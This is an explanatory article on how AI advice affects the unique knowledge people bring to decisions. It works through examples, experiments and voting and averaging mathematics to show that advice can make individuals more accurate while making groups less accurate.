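# Unique human knowledge in decisions made with AI: how it is lost, and whether people in the loop become mere inputs

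## What is unique human knowledge, and why keep a person in the loop?

A human in the loop is a person who takes part in a decision process alongside an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Examples are a doctor who reads a scan with the help of a detection program and a loan officer who signs off what a credit model proposes. In both cases the AI recommends an answer, and the person accepts or rejects it. Organisations that keep a person in the loop usually hope that the person will contribute unique human knowledge, which is what people know that the AI does not. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) used the phrase in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, a study of decisions made with AI advice. They found that advice made people more accurate, but that people contributed less unique knowledge.

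The phrase "human in the loop" originally referred to a control loop. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced the phrase in print to a 1958 report from the US Naval Research Laboratory, and the idea to work on missile fire control a few years earlier. Engineers there regarded the operator as a part of the machinery whose behaviour was awkwardly variable, and they wanted his task to be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". A second role, watching the system for safety, appeared almost from the start. By the early 1990s machine-learning researchers were using the phrase for people who train an algorithm, and in 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission took it to mean the ability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system. Because the phrase can refer to a component, a monitor, a teacher or an overseer, a firm that says it keeps "a human in the loop"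 tells outsiders very little about what that person does.

In automation the AI decides alone, while in augmentation it advises a person who decides. Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, argue that managers cannot fully separate the two, because augmentation often leads to automation. For example, experienced personnel managers at the bank JP Morgan Chase spent a year working with an AI system to find reliable predictors of how job candidates would perform. The bank then automated the assessment.

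One reason to keep a person in the loop is accuracy. A person and an AI have complementarity if their different strengths could make them more accurate together than either is alone, and removing the person gives up that potential. (Some researchers reserve the term for pairs that do outperform both members, but "could" is the safer definition because the potential so often goes unused.) Another reason is accountability. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes the standard advisory setting as one in which people remain answerable for the final decision, and *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) notes that many studies of AI advice concern decisions that people keep for legal, ethical or safety reasons. A third reason is values. The computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider proposed in 1960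 that people should set the goals and criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between, as Tong recounts in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026).

Of the arguments for keeping a person in the loop, only the argument from accuracy depends on unique human knowledge in the ordinary sense. A person who knows nothing the AI lacks can still be accountable for a decision.

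### Where it comes from

The simplest source of unique human knowledge is information that the AI never receives. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula may predict quite well that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning will predict better. Refining the formula doesn't help, because the broken leg is not among its inputs. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses "broken leg" for any case in which human judgement correctly identifies an algorithm's error.

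*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) counts such differences in available information among the sources of complementarity. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives that the more a person's information overlaps with the AI's, the narrower the range of AI ability within which the two together outperform either alone. This kind of knowledge stops being unique once someone gives the AI the missing input. If a hospital starts feeding nurses' notes to its model, for example, the nurses still know everything they knew before, but some of it is no longer unique to them.

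People also often solve problems without being able to describe accurately the rules they use. The economist David Autor called this Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues argue that if people cannot state their rules, a learning algorithm will struggle to copy those rules exactly, even from a large training set. They therefore expect that in every task to which the paradox applies, there should be something only the person can do.

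That is probably too confident. The paradox did hold back early AI, because programmers had to write the rules down, but a neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to state them. The experiment that accompanies the argument tested recognition of animals and everyday objects in photographs, which is about as tacit as a skill can be. The network beat the average person, though not on every image. Tacit skill is safest when it responds to something that never enters the data, such as a hesitation on the telephone, but then it is hardly distinct from information the AI does not receive.

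The remaining source is barely knowledge. Two imperfect judges who use different methods will fail on different cases, so the weaker one will still be right on some cases that the stronger one gets wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) put a mixed set of questions to GPT-5-mini, a small commercial language model, and to lay people recruited online. The model was right on 68.9% of items and the people's majority answer on 49.9%. On 8.9% of all items, the majority answer was right and the model was wrong.

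Some of what people get right and AI gets wrong follows a pattern. In one set of deception-detection questions, people caught attempts to manipulate a person, while the model caught technical threats. In another, people noticed red flags familiar from everyday fraud, while the model found sabotage hidden in routine operations. But some of it must be luck. Tossing a coin would, on average, give the right answer to half of the yes-or-no questions that an AI gets wrong, and a test would count those lucky answers as unique knowledge.

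### One hundred cases

Suppose a person and an AI judge the same 100 cases. The person is right on 70 and the AI on 80, and their errors are independent, so each is no more or less likely to be wrong when the other is. Then both are right on 56 cases (0.7 × 0.8 × 100), only the person on 14 (0.7 × 0.2 × 100), only the AI on 24 (0.3 × 0.8 × 100), and neither on 6. The 14 cases that only the person gets right are the unique human knowledge, and the only ones where asking this person could improve on the AI. Someone who could tell which of the two to believe in each case would be right on 94.

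We now assume that the person sees the AI's answer before committing to her own. In this example, her uptake of right advice, or how often she adopts correct advice when she would otherwise have been wrong, is 0.6. Her uptake of wrong advice, or how often she adopts incorrect advice when she would otherwise have been right, is 0.3. We also assume that the advice changes nothing when she and the AI would both have been right or both wrong.

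| Before advice | Cases | Person right, unadvised | Person right, advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the person right | 14 | 14 | 9.8 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 0 | 14.4 |
| Neither right | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 80.2 |

Her accuracy rises from 70 to 80.2, but her unique knowledge shrinks from 14 to 9.8. She gains 14.4 cases and loses 4.2, and an organisation that tracks only her accuracy will see the improvement but not the loss. The AI alone would have scored 80, so adding her to the decision improves accuracy by only 0.2 points.

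Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, distinguish two types of complementarity, and the example contains both. Between-task complementarity means that the person and the AI are good at different cases (here the 14 and the 24), so a manager could divide the cases between them. Within-task complementarity means that, on the same case, people accept right advice more readily than wrong advice (here 0.6 against 0.3). The amount of each determines whether advice is worth giving.

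Real counts are similar to the invented ones. In the photograph experiment, Fügener and colleagues asked 149 online workers to label 100 images, choosing from ten possible labels for each. The network labelled 77 correctly, and the workers averaged 71.7. When a worker was paired with the network, at least one of the two was right on an average of 89.9 images, so only the person was right on 12.9.

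Campagner and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel growths from video clips, first unaided and then with an AI's opinion. In 1,494 of 10,580 readings (14%), the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. After seeing the AI's advice, the doctors gave up 540 (36%) of those correct diagnoses. They also adopted the AI's diagnosis in 827 of the 1,078 readings where only the AI had been right. Overall, their accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

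The example assumes that people and AI make errors independently, which overstates how often the person is uniquely right. With independent errors, the workers would have been uniquely right on about 16.5 images rather than 12.9, and the endoscopists in about 2,200 readings rather than 1,494. People and AI get some of the same cases wrong, presumably because those cases are hard. Independence is still a convenient baseline, and Campagner and colleagues use a version of it in their formal model, though they call it idealised. The example also assumes that advice changes nothing when both were right or both were wrong, which is false too. In 245 of the endoscopy readings, doctor and AI were both wrong at first and the final diagnosis was right, and in 173 both were right at first and the final diagnosis was wrong.

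### What the count can and cannot measure

A person can be uniquely right only where the AI is wrong, so unique human knowledge, counted this way, can never exceed the AI's error rate, which is 20 cases in 100 in the example. If the AI is replaced with one that is right on 95 cases and the errors stay independent, the same person's count drops from 14 to 3.5, even though her abilities haven't changed. A falling count is evidence that people have lost something only if the AI has stayed the same, which is usually not true in comparisons across years or products.

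Dividing the number of cases where only the person is right by the number of the AI's mistakes solves part of this problem. The person in the example is right on 14 of the AI's 20 mistakes, or 70%, and if the person's errors are independent of the AI's, that share stays the same when the AI improves. Calculated the same way, the online workers were right on 56% of the network's mistakes, the endoscopists on 52% of their AI's mistakes, and the lay people Xu and colleagues recruited on about 29% of GPT-5-mini's mistakes.

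The endoscopists' figure should be compared with the 50% that random guessing would score, because Campagner and colleagues model each diagnosis as a choice between two answers. This comparison doesn't show that the doctors were guessing. The cases an AI gets wrong are harder than average, and some of them mislead people too, so real skill on one clip offsets a predictable error on another. Still, a raw count of the cases where only the person was right includes a good deal of chance, and measuring how much requires asking the same person the same sort of question more than once.

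Chance inflates the count, but a test can also undercount what people know, because it can credit only what its answer key contains. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient would refuse an operation whatever the scan showed. A test that scores only the diagnosis gives no credit for this knowledge, though it may determine what should be done. Xu and colleagues point out that many of the judgements for which people most want human oversight, such as whether an AI's behaviour fits what its users intended, have no agreed answer to score against. When the key rests on a consensus of experts, an expert who notices something the others missed is marked wrong.

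### Four kinds of loss

Talk of AI "eroding" human knowledge runs together at least four different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

A person who knows the right answer may still give way to contrary advice, so that her knowledge is lost to that decision. The 4.2 cases in the example and the 540 abandoned diagnoses are losses of this kind. She still has the knowledge, and she will give the right answers again if the hospital hides the advice. The loss is also easy to observe, since a researcher only needs to record her answer before and after she sees the advice.

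Unique knowledge also fades through disuse, though more slowly. This is deskilling, the decline of a person's unaided ability because a machine now does the work that maintained it, and Tong names it among the reasons why teams of people and AI disappoint. In the example, deskilling would lower the person's unaided score of 70. If it fell to 60, she would bring 12 cases of unique knowledge instead of 14 before seeing any advice, so hiding the advice would not restore the missing two. An employer would discover this only by repeatedly testing her without the AI, and few employers have a reason to do so while the advised results look good.

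Someone who learns the job with the AI already in place may never acquire the knowledge. Even repeated testing shows no decline in her case, because she was never at 70. She can only be compared with people who trained without the AI, and they probably differ from her in age, schooling and much else.

Finally, people may still know something that no longer reaches anyone else. When a person's advised answers go into the case notes, or into the data engineers use to train the next model, the record omits what she would have said without advice. In the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, she would have entered the right answer in 14 on her own, but with advice she enters the right answer in 9.8 and a wrong one in 10.2. She knows as much as she did before, but a new model trained on these records would learn from more wrong answers than right ones in the cases where the old model failed.

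## Do people give up what they know when an AI advises them?

People often give up what they know when an AI advises them, at least at the moment of deciding. The best-known evidence comes from a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues, who combined an analytical model, experiments and a simulation. They found that people who received advice became more accurate, but lost unique knowledge and converged on similar answers.

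Fügener and colleagues compared workers advised by an AI to the Borg in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. The Borg are a collective of part-organic, part-machine beings that forces captives to join and absorbs what they know. On this comparison, an advised worker has "strong individual performance but no human individuality". The comparison conveys how advised people become more alike, but it is misleading about where their knowledge goes. Unlike the Borg, the AI in the experiment learned nothing from the people it advised, so nobody gained anything when someone gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

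### Why some loss is almost built in

The arithmetic of the 100 cases in the previous section can be written as a formula. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right and *h* the share the person gets right unaided. Let *u* be her uptake of right advice and *w* her uptake of wrong advice. If the two make errors independently, then

advised accuracy = *h* + *a*(1 − *h*)*u* − (1 − *a*)*hw*

The term with *u* counts the cases she gains by accepting right advice (14.4 in the example), and the term with *w* counts the cases she loses by accepting wrong advice (4.2).

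Fügener, Walzner and Gupta use an equation of this form in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans* to derive the condition under which advice makes a person more accurate. Advice helps her if the AI's odds of being right, divided by her own, are greater than *w*/*u*. In the example, the AI's odds are 4 to 1 and the person's are 7 to 3, so the ratio is about 1.7, far above the *w*/*u* of 0.5 (0.3/0.6). Even someone who accepts wrong advice as readily as right advice, so that *w*/*u* is 1, gains from an AI that is more accurate than she is.

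Her unique knowledge is (1 − *a*)*h* before advice and (1 − *a*)*h*(1 − *w*) afterwards. It does not depend on how readily she accepts right advice. If she ever accepts wrong advice, it shrinks, however much her accuracy improves. The one exception is that seeing a wrong suggestion may occasionally prompt a right answer she would not have reached alone, as seems to have happened in some of the endoscopy readings.

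The direction of the 2021 result nearly follows from the definitions, because people who sometimes accept wrong advice will lose some correct answers. An experiment is useful for measuring how many they lose and whether the loss matters.

### The experiment

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta later reused the data and described the design in detail. On 8 August 2019, 458 people in the United States took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone labelled the same 100 photographs in random order, choosing from ten classes for each. The screen showed 13 example pictures beside each class name, such as "Swiss mountain dog", so a participant who had never heard of the breed could still compare the photograph with the examples.

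The adviser was Inception v3, an image-recognition network published in 2016. For each photograph, it estimates the probability of each class, and the experimenters used the most probable class as its recommendation. These recommendations were correct for 77 of the 100 photographs.

The experimenters assigned participants at random to three groups:

- 146 people worked unaided.
- 160 people saw the network's recommendation.
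- 152 people saw the recommendation and also how certain the network was.

Participants earned $1 for taking part, five cents for every correct label, and another $1 if they estimated their own score to within five images. Those who received advice could earn another 50 cents by answering a survey about trust. The session took 57 minutes on average and paid $5.77. About six in ten participants in each group had at least a bachelor's degree. Random assignment left the groups somewhat uneven (53% of the unaided group were women, against 38% of those who saw only the recommendation), though there is no obvious reason this would matter for labelling photographs.

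The network's advice made individuals more accurate. In simulations on these data, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta calculated that replacing one unaided person with the network would raise accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, while giving that person the network's advice would raise it by 11.7. Since the network scored 77%, these gains imply accuracy of about 68% for an unaided person and 80% for an advised one, slightly better than the network alone.

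### One person and ten

The damage appears when someone combines the answers. Combined independent judgements tend to beat most individual ones because separate errors cancel, an effect known as the wisdom of crowds. Fügener and colleagues used the experimental data to simulate groups, combining answers that participants had given alone, without meeting or discussing the images. They concluded that groups with AI advice were "far less effective" than groups without it.

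The later reanalysis shows where the damage occurs. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta drew groups of one to ten people from the data and fitted straight lines relating each group's accuracy to the network's certainty, *c*, which runs from 0 to 1. For one person, accuracy is 0.44 + 0.31*c* without advice and 0.24 + 0.74*c* with it. For ten people, it is 0.75 + 0.15*c* without advice and 0.20 + 0.83*c* with it. At three values of *c*, these lines give the following percentages.

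| Network's certainty | One person, unaided | One person, advised | Ten people, unaided | Ten people, advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 56 | 54 | 81 | 53 |
| 0.75 | 67 | 80 | 86 | 82 |
| 0.95 | 73 | 94 | 89 | 99 |

When the network's certainty about an image is 0.4, its advice lowers one person's accuracy by about three points, a drop few employers would notice. Having ten people vote instead of relying on one raises accuracy by about 25 points if nobody has seen the advice, but not at all if everybody has. People who have all seen the same wrong suggestion tend to make the same mistake, leaving too few others to outvote them.

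Advice helps a single person once the network's certainty exceeds about 0.47. The threshold is about 0.61 for a group of three, 0.75 for five and 0.81 for ten, so advice that helps a person who decides alone can be bad for her when she is one of ten. These thresholds, like the table, are calculated from published coefficients. The coefficients are rounded and a straight line is a crude summary of 100 photographs, so the second decimal place is not very reliable, but the rise in the threshold is much too large to be a rounding error.

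"Far less effective" may overstate the average loss at this group size. The single-person results imply that the network's average certainty was about 0.75, and at that level the advised group of ten is about four points behind the unaided group. It makes nearly a third more mistakes, which is serious, but gains on images where the network was sure partly offset the losses where it was unsure. An organisation whose AI is nearly always confident and correct would lose little by showing everyone its advice. An organisation that uses a panel only for doubtful cases would lose the most, because those are the cases where a panel is useful.

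The participants did not defer to the AI entirely. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta assume that the network's certainty matches its accuracy, in which case the network alone would be right on 40% of images at a certainty of 0.4. An advised person was right on about 54% of them, so people still rejected a good deal of bad advice. Adding more advised people did not improve accuracy further on those images, presumably because they accepted the same wrong suggestions.

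### Changing the advice

*The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making* (Taudien, Fügener and colleagues, 2022) reports that showing people how certain the AI was only slightly reduced the loss of unique human knowledge in the 2021 study. Participants in the third group saw the network's certainty on a four-point scale from "uncertain" to "certain", which could have helped them tell good advice from bad. They accepted less wrong advice than the people who saw only a recommendation, but also slightly less right advice, and their average accuracy barely changed.

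Judging by the fitted lines, showing people the certainty seems to help groups a little more than individuals. For ten people who saw it, accuracy is 0.36 + 0.66*c*, where *c* is the certainty. At a certainty of 0.4, that gives 62%, compared with 53% for a group that saw only the recommendation and 81% for an unaided group. At 0.75, it gives about 85.5%, close to the unaided group's 86%. Showing the certainty may therefore preserve some of the variety a group needs, even though it does almost nothing for individual accuracy. But this compares rough fits and would need its own test before anyone relied on it.

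Showing the network's certainty also affected people's confidence in their answers. Participants had rated their confidence in every answer from 1 to 4, and Taudien and colleagues analysed these ratings, which the 2021 study had not discussed. Without advice, average confidence was about 2.96 for wrong answers and 3.52 for right ones, a gap of 0.56. A bare recommendation raised confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones, to about 3.23 and 3.63, so the gap shrank to 0.40. When people also saw the network's certainty, the gap widened to about 0.67.

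The gap matters because confidence is one of the few signals colleagues have for deciding whose answer to trust. A group might try to use what its one correct member knows by listening to whoever is surest, and bare advice makes that harder. Taudien and colleagues call the effect "false comfort". Some of it may arise because advice changes which answers people get wrong. An advised person's mistakes include many where the network agreed with her, and agreement naturally makes people feel sure. But the pattern remained when the researchers accounted for how hard each photograph was, and a bare recommendation raised confidence most on the hard ones.

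Personalising the advice worked better. Fügener and colleagues found that it performed well for individuals and for groups, and Taudien and colleagues found that it did so at every group size tested. In *Managing AI Advice in Crowd Decision-Making*, Walzner, Fuegener and Gupta (2022) developed a version that accounts for how many people will judge the same case. Their theoretical model and numerical experiments indicate that as a crowd grows, the harm from wrong advice increases relative to the benefit from right advice, so a system should withhold more advice from larger crowds. In an image-labelling experiment, adjusting advice for crowd size reduced the harm from wrong advice and made the crowd more accurate.

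The fitted lines show why withholding advice can help. Suppose a system shows its recommendation to a group of ten only when its certainty exceeds 0.81. On an image at 0.4, everyone works unaided and the group scores 81% instead of 53%. On an image at 0.95, everyone sees the recommendation and the group scores 99% instead of 89%. Walzner and colleagues didn't test this rule, and the calculation ignores how people might react to missing advice. Those who notice it is missing may infer that the AI is unsure, and may then work harder or give up. The rule also requires an AI whose certainty reflects how likely it is to be right, and an organisation that knows in advance whether it will ask one person or ten.

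### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A person can also know that she has no answer. An organisation can use that knowledge, because an honest "I don't know" indicates that somebody should look further. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether advice makes people less willing to admit that they have no answer. In five online experiments with 3,132 participants in total, each person was asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer. Only some participants had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model.

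Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions so that the model would almost always be wrong. In the first experiment, participants queried it live. In the other four, they saw answers recorded from the first, three different ones per question. Of these 18 recorded answers, one (a green turtle) matches an answer the scoring accepted, and another (white football shirts with blue trim) comes close, since "white" was acceptable.

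In half of the conditions of the last three experiments, participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. The table gives the percentage of questions that people declined and the percentage they answered correctly.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
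|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live advice on request | 36 | 6 | – | – |
| Recorded advice on request | 44 | 3 | – | – |
| Confidence also rated, no money | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Confidence also rated, money at stake | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| No confidence rating, no money | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| No confidence rating, money at stake | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| Advice shown automatically, no money | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
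| Advice shown automatically, money at stake | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

Access to advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers in every version, whether people requested the advice or it appeared automatically. It also made people much more confident. In the experiment that measured confidence, when no money was at stake, the average rating on a 100-point scale was 30 without the AI and 76 with it.

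The columns of correct answers bear more directly on unique human knowledge. The model was almost always wrong, so a person who would have answered correctly unaided almost always knew something the model did not. Across the conditions without money, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it, a loss of about two thirds of their correct answers. With ten cents at stake, they lost between 40% and 48%, depending on the experiment. The endoscopists in the previous section, who had committed to a diagnosis before they saw the advice, gave up 36%.

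Some of those lost answers were probably guesses. The scoring accepted "green", "brown" or "blue" for the turtle, and "a car" for the vehicle a character drives. Someone who would have guessed green, but answered grey after reading that the turtle is grey, gave up a lucky guess. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people abandon their own answers than that they abandon firm knowledge.

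These experiments also cannot show whether advice of ordinary quality does more good than harm, because the AI was deliberately wrong nearly every time and gave people almost no chance to benefit from right advice. If it had usually been right, many of the missing "I don't know"s would have become correct answers, and few people would regret the change. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct.

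They also argue that the advice was so bad that participants who deferred to it cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. I think this judges the participants too harshly. Nobody warned them that the questions had been selected to defeat the model, and when the researchers checked several better-known models, those models answered most of the six questions correctly. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films has a fair reason to believe its answer to another film question.

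The effect of money suggests that participants still had much of the knowledge. When advice appeared automatically, participants in both payment conditions saw the same kind of suggestions, but those with ten cents at stake gave about twice as many correct answers (14% against 7%). A likely explanation is that people who cared more about being right overrode the advice more often. They could also have looked the answers up elsewhere, which the researchers did not record, but this is less likely because people without the AI had the same reason to do so, and money did not improve their accuracy in that experiment. In the two experiments where participants had to request advice, those with money at stake also requested it less, for example on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3.

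Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people decline more often and that access to AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments supported this prediction. Small payments made people somewhat more willing to say "I don't know" in some conditions, but with the AI available they never declined more than 8% of the questions.

### Unused or forgotten?

These results don't show that anyone forgot anything. The 2021 experiment measured the loss of unique knowledge by comparing participants who received advice with different participants who didn't. To find out whether advice had damaged anyone's ability, the experimenters would have had to take the advice away and have the same people label new photographs. Even then, a session of under an hour would be a poor test of whether skills fade.

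The participants also had little knowledge to lose. They were lay people, and the example pictures stayed on the screen, so most of what they knew about a Swiss mountain dog was what they could see by comparing photographs. Fügener and colleagues chose a task that needs no training because they expected its lessons to carry over to specialised work. That is plausible for the tendency to accept a wrong suggestion, but much less so for the loss of expertise that takes years to build, because the participants had no such expertise.

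The age of the network also matters, because Inception v3 gave only a label, whereas a language model that explains its answer fluently might persuade people more often when it is wrong. The film experiments used such a model and found heavy losses, but their questions and scoring differ too much from those used with the photographs to show whether fluency caused the losses.

People sometimes defer too little. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people responded too little to AI predictions, largely because they overestimated the precision of their own information. People can underuse AI advice and still lose unique knowledge. The person in the 100-case example ignores 40% of the advice that would have corrected her, yet still gives up 30% of the answers that only she had right. Telling her to trust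 the AI less would save some of those answers, but it would also leave more of her own mistakes uncorrected.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. A participant who sees a confident label may never compare the photograph with the 13 examples, and so never form an answer of her own for the AI to overrule. Asking her afterwards what she thought would not recover that answer, because she would still have to look at the photograph properly.

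## Why can better-informed individuals make a worse group?

In the 2021 image-labelling study, simulated panels of advised people did worse than unaided panels on images where the network was unsure. Fairly simple mathematics explains why this happens, how large a group must be before the effect matters, and when it doesn't matter.

### Voting

The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785, and *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) restates it in modern form. The theorem covers voters who choose between two answers, err independently, and are each right with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority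 of nine 90%. If the probability is below one half, the chance that the majority is right falls toward zero as the group grows. When each of eleven voters is right 40% of the time, their majority is right only about 25% of the time.

The theorem depends on that independence. Nine people who all copy the same AI in effect cast one vote, so their majority is exactly as accurate as the AI.

Most people copy the AI only some of the time. The person in the 100-case example is right on 70% of cases unaided, and her uptake is 0.6 for right advice and 0.3 for wrong advice. When the AI is right, she is right 88% of the time (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6). When it is wrong, she is right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The table shows how often a majority of such people would be right, assuming they vote on yes-or-no questions and only the shared advice links their errors.

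| People voting | Unadvised (%) | All advised by the same AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 80.2 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 86.5 |
| 5 | 83.7 | 88.5 |
| 9 | 90.1 | 89.3 |
| 101 | over 99.9 | 88.4 |

Advice helps one person a great deal and a group of five somewhat. It slightly harms a group of nine, and a crowd of 101 would do far better without it.

The large crowd fails because each advised member is right only 49% of the time when the AI is wrong, so adding members makes the majority more likely to be wrong in those cases. As the crowd grows, its accuracy falls towards 80%, the AI's own accuracy. If uptake of wrong advice were 0.25 instead of 0.3, each member would be right in 52.5% of those cases, and a big enough crowd would again approach 100% accuracy, though slowly. A large crowd's success therefore depends on whether its members' unaided accuracy multiplied by (1 − uptake of wrong advice)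 stays above one half. A slight change in how readily people give way to the AI can move the product across that threshold, and nobody would notice this from individual scores.

Real voters share some errors even without AI advice, so the unadvised column overstates how much actual groups would gain from having more members.

### Averaging

Many judgements are numbers, such as a sales forecast or the value of a house, and groups usually combine numbers by averaging them. For averages there is an exact identity:

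group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates

The variance here is the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the group's mean. The proof starts from the fact that each member's error is the group's error plus her deviation from the mean. Squaring this gives the group's squared error, her squared deviation, and a cross term. When we average over the members, the cross terms cancel because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

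Suppose the true value is 100 and four people guess 70, 90, 110 and 140. An AI then estimates 110, and each person moves their guess halfway towards it. The last column shows what would have happened if the AI had estimated 98 instead.

| | No advice | AI says 110 | AI says 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 70, 90, 110, 140 | 90, 100, 110, 125 | 84, 94, 104, 119 |
| Average individual squared error | 675 | 206.25 | 167.25 |
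| Variance of the guesses | 668.75 | 167.19 | 167.19 |
| Group's squared error | 6.25 | 39.06 | 0.06 |

An AI that estimates 110 is more accurate than the average person in the group, with a squared error of 100 compared with 675. Its advice cuts the average individual squared error by more than two thirds, but makes the group's squared error six times as large. Before the advice, two people's estimates were too low and two were too high, so their errors nearly cancelled. The advice moved all four estimates towards 110, which was itself too high.

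The AI's advice helps or harms the group depending on where it moves the mean. The four people's mean was 2.5 too high. Moving halfway to an AI that is 10 too high leaves it 6.25 too high, while moving halfway to an AI that is 2 too low leaves it only 0.25 too high. The variance falls by the same amount in both cases, yet the last column shows that the group improves when the AI says 98, so the identity does not imply that a group should protect its variance. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) draws the same distinction, defining useful diversity as weakly correlated errors "rather than mere spread among the estimates". Inviting people who guess at random, for example, could add plenty of spread but would make the group less accurate.

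### How many judges are ten judges?

A single question can come out either way, so what an organisation needs to know is how its group will do over many questions. Suppose *n* people are equally accurate, their errors average out to zero over many questions, and the errors of any two of them have correlation *r*. Then averaging the *n* estimates reduces error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

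effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Kish's 1965 work on survey samples. Interviewing ten members of one family provides less information than interviewing ten strangers, and the formula measures the difference.

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation (*r*) of 0.05 count as about 6.9 independent judges, but only about 1.8 if the correlation is 0.5. The effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 when *r* is 0.5. Recruiting more people therefore hardly helps at that correlation, since even a thousand would count as slightly fewer than two independent judges.

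Advice can easily produce a correlation that high. Take ten people with independent errors and an AI that is as accurate as each of them, with errors independent of theirs. If everyone moves halfway to the AI's estimate, half of each person's remaining squared error comes from the AI, so any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5. This halves each person's average squared error, because she now averages two estimates, but the average squared error of the group's mean estimate rises to 2.75 times what it was.

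By the same calculation, if each person moves halfway toward the AI's estimate, advice improves a group of *n* only if the AI's average squared error is less than 3/*n* times one person's. Someone who decides alone gains even from an AI with nearly three times her own squared error, because averaging two independent estimates cancels some of their error. A group of ten gains only if the AI's squared error is below 0.3 times one person's. Between those limits, which must include many commercial products, advice makes each of the ten people more accurate but their combined estimate less accurate.

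Discussion can still make a group's decisions more accurate. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models estimated the number of plastic disks in a glass jar from 14 photographs. Averaging 12 estimates that groups of models had agreed on after discussion gave much lower error than averaging 36 estimates from models working alone. Navajas and colleagues had found a similar pattern in people in 2018. Discussion makes the errors of a group's members more alike, but it can also expose a bad argument, which shrinks the error they share. Averaging across several separate groups then cancels much of the remaining error. Giving every group a recommendation from the same AI would remove the benefit of averaging across groups.

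### Chess openings

*Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) provides field evidence that a shared AI makes people more alike. The study covers 403,010 games that 52,251 people played against bots on Lichess, a free chess site. After a game, a player can ask Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any person, to grade every move and show what would have been better. Players requested this analysis for 15% of games, and about twice as often after a win (21%) as after a loss (11%).

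Riedl and Bogert measured variety by scoring how evenly each day's chess games were spread over a standard list of openings, the first moves of a game. Groups of players who had requested more AI analysis in the past used a narrower set of openings (correlation −0.59). This could be a selection effect, because keen players may both request more analysis and specialise more.

The site's software updates offered a better test. Of the 42 major updates between November 2020 and June 2023, 24 involved the analysis feature. The variety of openings was 0.14 standard deviations lower in the 15 days after these updates than in the 15 days before (p = 0.043), and 0.27 lower with 30-day windows. After the other 18 updates, variety was 0.19 standard deviations higher. It barely changed when the same comparison was made at 100 randomly chosen dates, which suggests that the method doesn't find changes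 where there are none.

This is decent evidence, but the main estimate only just passes the usual threshold for significance. An update counted as related to AI if its release notes contained the word "analysis", and the argument depends on the assumption that such updates led people to use the feature more. The study also establishes convergence but not harm. Chess players don't pool their moves into a group decision, and when a thousand of them drop an opening because Stockfish shows it is bad, variety falls but they lose nothing of value.

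Players who requested analysis of their losses did improve, but once Riedl and Bogert adjusted for motivation, the analysis itself had no average effect on how accurately people played. If that adjustment is right, the players became more alike without becoming better on average, which complicates the idea that they were "better informed".

### Brainstorming

Convergence does more harm when a group is looking for ideas, because the group needs one excellent idea and the average quality doesn't matter. Suppose each idea has a one in ten chance of being worth pursuing. Ten unrelated ideas have a 65% chance of including at least one good idea, while ten versions of the same idea have a 10% chance. Even if an AI doubled every idea's chance of being worth pursuing, ten people who all submitted the same AI suggestion would have only a 20% chance of a good idea.

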